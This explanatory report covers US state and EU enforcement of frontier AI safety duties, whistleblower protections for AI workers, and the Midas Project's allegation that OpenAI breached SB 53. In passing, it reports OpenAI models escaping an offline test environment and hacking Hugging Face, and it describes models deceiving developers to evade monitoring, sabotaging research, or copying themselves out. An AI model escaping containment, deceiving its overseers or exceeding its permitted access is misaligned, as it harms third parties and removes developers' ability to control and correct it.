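# How evidence of AI developers' safety failures reaches governments and leads to enforcement

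## Which safety duties governments can enforce, and who enforces them

Public bodies enforce AI safety duties by investigating AI developers for breaches of safety-related law and seeking penalties, settlements or changes of conduct when they find one. This enforcement mainly concerns the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The enforcers include US state attorneys general, who are their states' chief legal officers and can sue in the state's name, and the European Commission, which supervises such companies under the European Union's AI Act. Both depend on others for most of their evidence, because developers, their employees and contractors, the auditors they hire, and sometimes the victims hold the test logs, internal messages and first-hand knowledge of how a model behaved.

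### From a fact to a penalty

The steps from that evidence to a penalty are the same whoever starts the process. Someone who knows what happened needs a channel, such as a hotline, an official form or a newspaper, that reaches an authority with legal power over the matter. The authority then investigates, after which it may settle with the developer, issue an order if the law allows, file a lawsuit, or drop the case.

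One recent case went from incident to lawsuit in about four months. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment, connected to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, discussed it at a conference in September, and sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, Bonta would have depended on Hugging Face or a willing employee for the information.

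An authority cannot punish a developer merely for doing something dangerous. It has to show that the developer broke a legal duty, and the duties are a good deal narrower than the dangers. California's frontier AI statute, known by its bill number SB 53, is a clear example, because it contains no ban on losing control of a model. What a developer must do is report a "critical safety incident". The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has four kinds of event under that name:

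- access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, without authorisation and with death or bodily injury as the result;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident;
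- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a model breaks into another company's servers but injures nobody and does modest damage, the incident probably falls outside all of these except the one on deception. Even when an incident qualifies, the violation is failing to report it. A developer that loses control of a model does not violate SB 53 if it reports the loss on time, has followed its own published procedures and has told the truth about them.

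Authorities can enforce legal duties from frontier AI statutes, laws that apply to every business, and commitments that a developer has made binding on itself.

### Frontier AI statutes

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers of the largest AI models, and the three laws share most of their wording. They apply to "frontier developers", who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on "large" ones, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents. It must not make materially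 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, but a statement made in good faith and on reasonable grounds does not violate this rule.

The most substantive duty is to comply with the framework, which the developer writes itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators shortly before the final votes, notes that the bill sets no particular standards. A developer must address ten listed topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, but it chooses those thresholds. It can also change them if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. A precise framework therefore exposes a developer to more liability than a vague one. New York's legislators seem to have seen this problem, since their law requires developers to describe "in detail"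 how they "handle" each topic, while California's requires them to describe how they "approach" it.

Under the California section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), a large frontier developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can bring the case. Smaller frontier developers also have to report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses for that duty cover only large developers in California and the other two states. A smaller company that hides an incident therefore faces no fine under those clauses.

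Earlier versions of these laws can mislead readers, because the bills were cut back before enactment. According to the California committee's analysis, SB 53 lost independent audits from 2030, a maximum penalty of $10 million, and several kinds of incident that had counted even when no harm followed. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was similarly cut back after it first passed in 2025. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) still has the original text, with a maximum penalty of $10 million. A replacement became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026). Its text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

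Illinois has the same two ceilings in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but it kept the audit requirement that California dropped. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The Illinois attorney general will therefore have little basis during 2027 for punishing a developer that departs from its safety framework.

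The European Union regulates the same companies under Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which cover providers of general-purpose AI models (companies that place broadly capable models on the EU market). All providers must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

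These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. It can impose a fine itself, without suing, if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* confirms that the July 2026 amendments kept the 3% figure. The Commission can impose the same fine on a provider that withholds requested documents or refuses it access to a model, without proving that the model was unsafe.

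### General law

Attorneys general enforced older laws against companies long before frontier AI statutes existed, and the RAISE Act and SB 315 expressly preserve duties under other laws. The most useful of these older laws is consumer protection law, which prohibits deceptive business practices and, in many states, unfair ones. A developer that advertises safeguards it does not have may therefore be liable even if no AI statute covers the failure. Florida relied on consumer protection law when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, also alleging negligence, fraud and public nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General cites a power to enforce both the state's consumer statute and judge-made common law in the public interest.

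Public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers or interferes with the public at large, and a court can order the person responsible to stop. Bonta combines it with consumer law in his case against OpenAI. New York's SHIELD Act requires reasonable protection of personal data, so it helps only where a failure puts such data at risk. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers hacking, but it requires intentional access without authorisation, and a developer whose AI agents broke into a company's systems unasked will deny the intent. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) lists both statutes among the unit's tools. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced the unit on 17 November 2026, and it will also lead enforcement of the RAISE Act.

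General law covers a broad range of conduct, but it is uncertain how courts will apply it to AI. In a nuisance case, the state must persuade a judge that an old doctrine fits autonomous software, while under SB 53 an attorney general has to compare a developer's conduct with a published document.

At the federal level, only general law applies. Congress had enacted no binding statute on frontier AI safety by autumn 2026, and still had not in late November, when Crowell & Moring wrote of new congressional majorities that "promise federal legislative action on AI". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. It usually cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first breach, and must instead secure an order and then prove that the company violated it.

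### Commitments that a developer has made binding

A company's promise to test its models carefully can become legally enforceable in several ways, even though it is not itself law. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer is liable if it departs from its own safety framework. Consumer law can also treat a false public promise as a deceptive practice. According to the Associated Press, Bonta argues that OpenAI's assurances about safety and security were deceptive.

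A developer can also take on safety duties by signing an agreement with an authority. California attorney general Rob Bonta was among the officials who cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, on the basis of a binding agreement under which an internal committee reviews the safety and security of each model. This account comes from Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a second-hand summary of a Politico report, so the exact terms may differ. If they are as described, California could hold OpenAI to duties that bind no other developer, without having to show that a statute imposes the same duties.

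### The duties compared

The last column of the table concerns the private right of action, a statutory permission for private persons to sue over a violation.

| Duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start date | May private persons sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53:** publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, make no materially false safety statements | California attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | No; only the attorney general can seek the penalty |
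| **New York RAISE Act:** largely the same duties, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | New York attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 | No |
| **Illinois SB 315:** largely the same duties, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | Illinois attorney general; the state emergency management agency for disclosure statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | No |
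| **EU AI Act, Articles 53 to 55:** documentation and transparency; for systemic-risk models also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | The articles create no such right; national law decides |
| **State consumer law:** no deceptive and, in many states, no unfair business practices | State attorneys general | Varies: $10,000 per violation in Florida, $2,500 under California's Unfair Competition Law | Long in force | Often, within limits that differ by state |
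| **FTC Act, section 5:** no unfair or deceptive practices | Federal Trade Commission | Usually none for a first breach; above $50,000 per violation of an FTC order | Long in force | No |

The maximum fines differ widely. SB 53's $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it, while a provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion risks up to €600 million, or 3%, under the AI Act. The American amounts apply to each violation, however, and the penalty clauses of the state AI statutes do not define how to count violations, so a month in which a developer ignored its framework could count as one violation or thirty. Counting matters even more in consumer law. If a court treats every misled customer as a separate violation, California's $2,500 penalty reaches SB 53's $1 million ceiling with 400 customers.

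SB 53's penalty section also provides only monetary penalties. Bonta is using nuisance and consumer law to ask the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and take away its profits from the conduct he alleges. For a company of OpenAI's size, those remedies may matter more than a fine.

### Complaints, reports and lawsuits

When people talk about "filing" something to get a government to act, they can mean procedures with very different effects. An administrative complaint is a request for an authority to investigate. Usually anyone can send one, including researchers, customers and campaign groups. It does not start a court case, and the authority may decline to pursue it, a freedom lawyers call enforcement discretion.

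California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain incidents to the state, within 15 days for most incidents in California and within 72 hours in the other two states. Failing to report is itself a violation, but a report may not lead to enforcement, because the office that receives it may have no power to sue. In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review their reports and can choose whether to review those from the public, but only the attorney general can seek penalties. The office that receives reports in New York must consider passing them on to the attorney general but need not pass them on. Illinois avoids this gap by having developers report to the attorney general and the emergency management agency at the same time. All three states exempt these reports from public-records requests, so outsiders will rarely be able to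 tell whether a known incident was reported to the officials who could act on it.

Once someone files a lawsuit, the developer has to answer it, and a judge can compel the developer to hand over evidence. Attorneys general sue under powers from statutes and common law. A private person needs both a legal basis for the claim and standing, which means a stake in the dispute that the court recognises, usually an injury of their own. An employee or researcher who only knows that a developer broke the law will usually lack standing, however good their evidence.

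## Reports from employees and contractors in the United States

Employees and contractors often learn of a safety failure before anyone outside the company. Most have to report it to an authority rather than sue, and they risk their jobs by reporting. No single federal law protects private-sector workers who report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal protections cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that most warnings about AI safety fall outside them. Workers therefore depend mainly on state law, which often treats reports of lawbreaking very differently from reports of dangers that break no law.

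### The staff and concerns that SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 added a chapter to the state's Labor Code, beginning at section 1107, for employees of frontier developers of any size. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for making certain disclosures, or adopt a policy or sign a contract that prevents such disclosures. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests whether a model can help make biological weapons clearly qualifies. A security engineer who guards the model's weights probably does too, because stealing weights is a critical safety incident if someone is hurt as a result.

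The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and truthful statements. The belief may turn out to be wrong, but a reasonable person with the same information must have been able to reach it, so a test log or an internal message helps far more than office rumour.

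Reports of danger are protected only if the risk is catastrophic, a threshold that Sayidali and colleagues criticise. They also consider a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face hack and warned a government body, and they find it unclear whether existing law would protect that person. Under SB 53, protection would depend largely on what the employee reported. A warning that a model might break into another company's servers would probably not qualify unless the employee could explain how this might cause mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. A report that the test environment lacked a safeguard promised in OpenAI's safety framework would qualify however small the danger, because departing from the framework violates SB 53.

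### Staff who fall outside it

SB 53's employee chapter does not cover most people at an AI company, because they have no formal responsibility for critical safety incidents. It would not cover, for example, an engineer who builds data pipelines and notices that colleagues altered the results of a hazard test before publication. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, does cover this engineer. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule, to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. Publishing false test results may well violate SB 53, which is a state statute.

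Suppose the company has followed its framework and told the truth, but the same engineer believes that its models are becoming dangerous faster than its controls are improving. Section 1102.5 does not protect the engineer, because there is no violation to report. A colleague on the risk team with the same worry could rely on SB 53 if the danger were catastrophic in scale.

Contractors are worse off because both laws protect only employees. A freelance tester who spends months trying to make a model misbehave may know more about its failures than most of the developer's staff, but the developer can end the contract after a report without violating either law. The tester's best argument may be that the developer has misclassified an employee as a contractor. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves that it does not control the work, that the work is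 outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent trade doing the same kind of work. Testing AI models is arguably part of an AI developer's usual business, although the law exempts some professions from this test. If a staffing agency employs the tester, section 1102.5 binds the agency, but that does not necessarily stop the developer from asking the agency to replace the tester.

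For an engineer without a risk role, general whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois cover more than California's frontier AI law. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects workers who reasonably believe that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of casualties, and it extends to former employees and self-employed contractors. Illinois has also protected reports of substantial and specific dangers since 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* is therefore too generous on some points when it calls California's law imperfect but still the best protection any state offers.

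### Where a report can go

SB 53 protects disclosures to the California attorney general, to a federal authority, to a person with authority over the employee, and to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee may also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the developers' own incident reports. An employee who writes to it must rely on section 1102.5, which covers any government agency but requires a suspected violation. Neither law protects someone who goes to a newspaper or posts a warning online.

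Large frontier developers must also provide an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. To use it, an employee need only believe in good faith that a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 exists. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report.

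An internal report can get a problem fixed quickly, and it prevents senior managers from claiming later that nobody told them. However, SB 53 does not require the company to pass these reports on to the state. An employee needs only an honest belief to use the internal channel, but the ban on retaliation covers only employees with reasonable cause for their belief, so an honest employee with weak grounds may use the channel properly and still have no protection.

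On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, issued an alert urging workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices to her office. Anyone with relevant inside knowledge can file a complaint confidentially and anonymously through the office's secure whistleblower portal, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The alert does not name any company or investigation. James said that AI's promise was "no excuse for using this technology to break the law", as quoted in Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI*.

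James asked for these reports more than three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. Until then, her office can act on them only under older law, such as the SHIELD Act or the office's general powers over fraud and other illegal conduct. A worker who reports in December 2026 that a developer ignores its own safety framework may be describing conduct that is not yet punishable under the RAISE Act. The report is still useful if the practice continues into January, when James's new AI enforcement unit can apply the Act.

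The alert may also affect companies before anyone files a complaint. In a commentary on Mondaq, a law firm advises AI companies to expect reports from current and former employees and contractors, and to consider reviewing their practices first. The firm adds that a company that reasonably anticipates an investigation may have to preserve its documents. If companies follow this advice, investigators will find more evidence when a report arrives.

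The alert itself does not protect anyone from retaliation. Section 740 protects workers in New York, but they must make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor before going to a public body, a condition that someone filling in an online form could easily miss. The law makes exceptions, including for an imminent and serious danger and for cases where the worker reasonably expects the supervisor to destroy evidence. An engineer in San Francisco can also use the New York portal, but will normally have to rely on California law for protection.

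### Confidentiality agreements

AI companies ask their staff to sign confidentiality agreements when they join and sometimes further agreements when they leave. Some of the terms are ordinary protections for trade secrets. The agreements can also stop a person who has seen a violation from reporting it, even when a court would refuse to enforce them, because few people will risk a lawsuit to find out.

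OpenAI's exit agreements are the best-known example. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned (Sayidali et al.). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did little for them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

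The following month, whistleblowers reported the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for informing the SEC. OpenAI said it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* notes that five senators also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to demand information.

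The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits any action to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement over such communications. The SEC does not have to show that anyone stayed silent. In the SEC's first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that threatened staff with discipline if they discussed internal investigations without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no one the form had stopped from coming forward. The rule also applies to privately held companies. One of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, paid $225,000 in 2023 because its separation agreements made departing staff waive their right to whistleblower awards.

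Rule 21F-17 protects only communications with the SEC about securities law. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous has nothing to report to the SEC unless the company has also misled investors, for example by claiming safeguards it does not have. California law protects more kinds of reports. SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making the disclosures it protects, and section 1102.5 forbids any employer to adopt a policy that prevents employees from reporting suspected violations to the government.

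### Trade secrets and documents

A developer can also sue a worker under trade secret law, since test results, training methods and descriptions of a model's weaknesses may all be trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives workers, including contractors and consultants, immunity from such claims under both federal and state law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A worker who sues over retaliation may also use the secret in court if they file any documents containing it under seal. An employer whose confidentiality agreement with a worker omits notice of this immunity cannot recover punitive damages or lawyers' fees from that worker under the Act.

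The federal immunity from trade secret liability depends on a "suspected violation of law". An AI worker who gives the attorney general confidential test results to show that a developer has broken its safety framework can claim the immunity, but one who shares them to show that a model is dangerous, without suspecting a violation, probably cannot. SB 53 may protect a covered employee in the second situation from retaliation, but it does not mention trade secret liability. The federal immunity does not mention claims for breach of contract.

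None of these laws gives workers a general right to copy files. The Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly leaves people liable for obtaining material by unlawful access. Even a worker who had proper access may have to prove their purpose in court. This happened to Timothy Loftus, an employee of the insurer Unum who took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. In 2016 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss Unum's trade secret claim at an early stage, because it did not yet have the facts to decide whether he was immune. In 2017 a federal court in San Diego was more receptive to Charles Erhart, an internal auditor who had copied files from his bank. It declined to rule out his whistleblower defence to the bank's claims, and considered his reasons for taking each kind of document important.

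Workers are therefore safest if they copy only documents that they use in their job and that bear on the suspected violation, and take them to a lawyer before anyone else. A worker can often avoid copying by telling the authority what a document is called, who wrote it and where the company stores it, so that investigators can demand it. This works less well if the company deletes its records quickly. Copying a model's weights is almost never worthwhile, because the weights prove little about the company's conduct and copying them may itself be a serious security breach.

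### Anonymity

The California attorney general must keep the identities of hotline callers and their employers confidential during the initial review. New York lets people report anonymously. But the content of a report can still reveal who wrote it. If it describes a meeting that only five people attended, for example, the developer can narrow the search to those five.

Anonymity can also make a case harder to pursue. Investigators cannot question someone who has left no means of contact, and they may struggle to authenticate the documents that person sent. Retaliation can also be harder to prove, because an employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, which is difficult if the company can plausibly deny knowing who made it. A worker can partly avoid these problems by reporting anonymously through a lawyer, who can pass on questions and keep a dated record of the disclosure.

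Outsiders know little about how many AI employees make reports. From 2027, the California attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the reports received from covered employees, which should give the first official indication of how many do.

### What follows retaliation

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue the developer without waiting for the attorney general. The employee must first show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, demotion or other penalty. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report. The court may award lawyers' fees to an employee who wins. It may also order temporary relief during the case, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees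 when deciding whether to do so.

The same burden of proof applies under section 1102.5, which also allows lawyers' fees and a penalty of up to $10,000, paid to the employee. These rules favour workers because the company usually holds the evidence of its own motives, but they help only if the original report qualified for protection. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Harm to children who use a chatbot would rarely meet SB 53's threshold for a single catastrophic incident, so an executive in her position would probably need to show that she had reported a violation of law before the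 developer had to prove anything.

Even a successful retaliation case does not enforce the safety duty that the employee was worried about. In his lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for example, Devin Kim alleges that the company retaliated against him after he gave warnings internally. In a retaliation case, the court mainly decides whether the warnings were legally protected and whether they contributed to how the company treated the employee. It can decide both without determining whether the company's models were safe, and a settlement would leave both questions undecided. Any compensation goes to the employee, and the company does not necessarily have to change how it tests or releases its models.

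A lawsuit like Kim's can still help an authority, such as an attorney general, decide what to investigate, because the complaint is usually public and the employee's lawyers can demand internal documents. But the court may seal the most useful documents because they often contain trade secrets, and many employment contracts require private arbitration, where the public sees no filings.

### How often whistleblowers suffer retaliation

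Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, tried to measure what happens to people who report wrongdoing. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews, press reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields, including the whistleblower's job and motives and the first and last recipients of the report. They left a field empty if the evidence was weak.

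Of the 30 whistleblowers studied, 17 certainly suffered retaliation and the sources are unclear about three more, which puts the rate between 57 and 67%. Between 20 and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least 13% received death threats. At least 90% worked for the organisation they reported. Half first went to someone inside it, but at least 83% eventually went to someone outside, which suggests that many people turn to an authority only after an internal report has failed.

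The 57 to 67% retaliation rate does not give the odds for an AI employee considering a hotline call. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the lists contain famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded in exposing wrongdoing. Retaliation may make a case famous, which would push the rate up, but the lists also omit people whom their employers silenced completely, which would push it down. Only 13% of the sample sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to this selection of famous cases, since an anonymous whistleblower makes a poorer news story. The sample is also small. Even if it were a random draw from all whistleblowers, a standard 95% confidence interval around 17 cases in 30 would run from about 39 to 73%.

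The study can show how retaliation happens and what discourages people who do come forward. At least 43% of the sample feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. A stronger ban on retaliation addresses only the fear, so an authority that wants more reports also has to convince people that it will act on them.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would give AI workers federal protection for reporting "AI violations" and AI security vulnerabilities, meaning lapses that could let outsiders steal or hack certain AI technology. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), AI violations include breaches of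 federal law and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety.

The bill therefore covers dangers that break no law. Its wording, a "substantial and specific" danger, is almost the same as SB 53's, but it does not require the danger to come from a catastrophic risk. This standard has protected federal employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The engineer who thinks that a model is becoming too capable for its controls could report this under the bill without holding a risk role, if the danger was specific enough. Violating SB 53 would not breach federal law, however, so an employee who reported a violation would also have to show a danger or else rely on California's protections.

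Accounts differ on whether the bill covers contractors. Legal 500 says it covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues say contractors were added only in a nearly identical text, which Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If Congress passed the amendment, the freelance tester in California would gain protection that state law does not offer.

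LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill, lists Congress, the Justice Department and the worker's own boss among those to whom workers could report. The remedies it lists include reinstatement with double back pay. The bill offers no reward for informants. Workers would have six years to file a claim, according to Legal 500. The bill would also bar companies from forcing these disputes into arbitration under clauses signed beforehand, so more of them would reach open court.

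*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chair of the Senate committee responsible for it. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that avoids a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

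The proposal could also pass as part of the defence bill, whose contents legislators were still arguing over at the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a push to add restrictions on chip exports to the final text. If neither version of the proposal passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will have majorities in both chambers.

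## Complaints from outside researchers and watchdog groups

People outside an AI company can read what it publishes and test the models it sells, but they cannot read its internal messages. SB 53 made the published documents much more useful to outsiders by making large developers' safety frameworks binding. An attorney general does not have to act on a complaint or even answer it, so a good complaint gives investigators a reason to think a violation is likely and names the documents that would confirm it.

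### Building a complaint from public documents

A complainant first needs a duty that binds the company. Of the many promises developers publish, SB 53 enforces only those in the framework a developer adopts to comply with the statute. Gallagher gives an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written on behalf of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a fairly thin Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Someone who found Anthropic violating the voluntary policy would have to rely on another law, such as the ban on deceptive business practices.

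The complainant then needs evidence of what the company did. The company's own publications are the best source, because it can hardly deny having written them. Even a state with investigative powers relies on them. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General alleged the company's public statements on "personal knowledge" and everything else on "information and belief", a legal phrase for facts the plaintiff believes but has not confirmed first-hand. Complainants should save a dated copy of every page they cite, since a developer can revise its framework.

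Finally, the complainant compares the company's conduct with its duty and identifies the internal record that would show whether the company fell short. An attorney general can compel a company to produce documents, but has to know which ones to demand. A request for the safeguards report on a named model is hard to misunderstand, whereas a request for "everything about safety" is likely to lead to months of argument.

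### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the case might become the first test of the law.

The allegation is based on a table in OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If a model reaches "High" capability in cybersecurity, the table requires safeguards against misalignment that meet a High standard for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means a model causing harm on its own initiative, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. The framework covers misuse by people separately.

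OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes this as the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. The Midas Project said OpenAI had nevertheless not put the required misalignment safeguards in place. Because the clause requiring them concerns OpenAI's own use of the model, the company may have departed from it before any customer had access.

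OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the system card, OpenAI had already called the wording "ambiguous" and explained that it meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

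The words "in conjunction with" appear in the column of the framework's table that describes the risks, but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI can answer that the safeguards are meant to reduce the risks listed beside them, and that the only misalignment risk in that row involves long-range autonomy. It can also note that the safeguards are labeled "guidelines" in their column's heading.

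The framework also lists a model's lack of autonomous capability among the claims OpenAI may make to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have argued the point in a safeguards report, with evidence, rather than treating it as a reason the safeguards weren't needed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, before anyone had a stake in this dispute. On the wording alone, the Midas Project has the stronger case.

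Critics also argue that OpenAI would have violated its safety framework even under its own interpretation of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, notes in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, and says it should have done the same for autonomy. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. However, the framework classes autonomy as a subject for further research and sets no High threshold for it, so it does not clearly require safeguards when a model's level of autonomy is uncertain.

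The published test results do not settle the question either. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, but Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations.

The table below separates what anyone could read in February from what only the state could compel OpenAI to produce.

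| Question | Public evidence | Records the state could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Did the clause apply to this model? | OpenAI said it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity | The capabilities report that went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| Did OpenAI use the model internally on a large scale? | OpenAI named it among its internally deployed models and described monitoring of all internal Codex use through standard tools | Start dates, numbers of users and the permissions the model had |
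| Did the safeguards meet the High standard? | OpenAI said its monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment | Any unpublished safeguards report and the group's decision on it |
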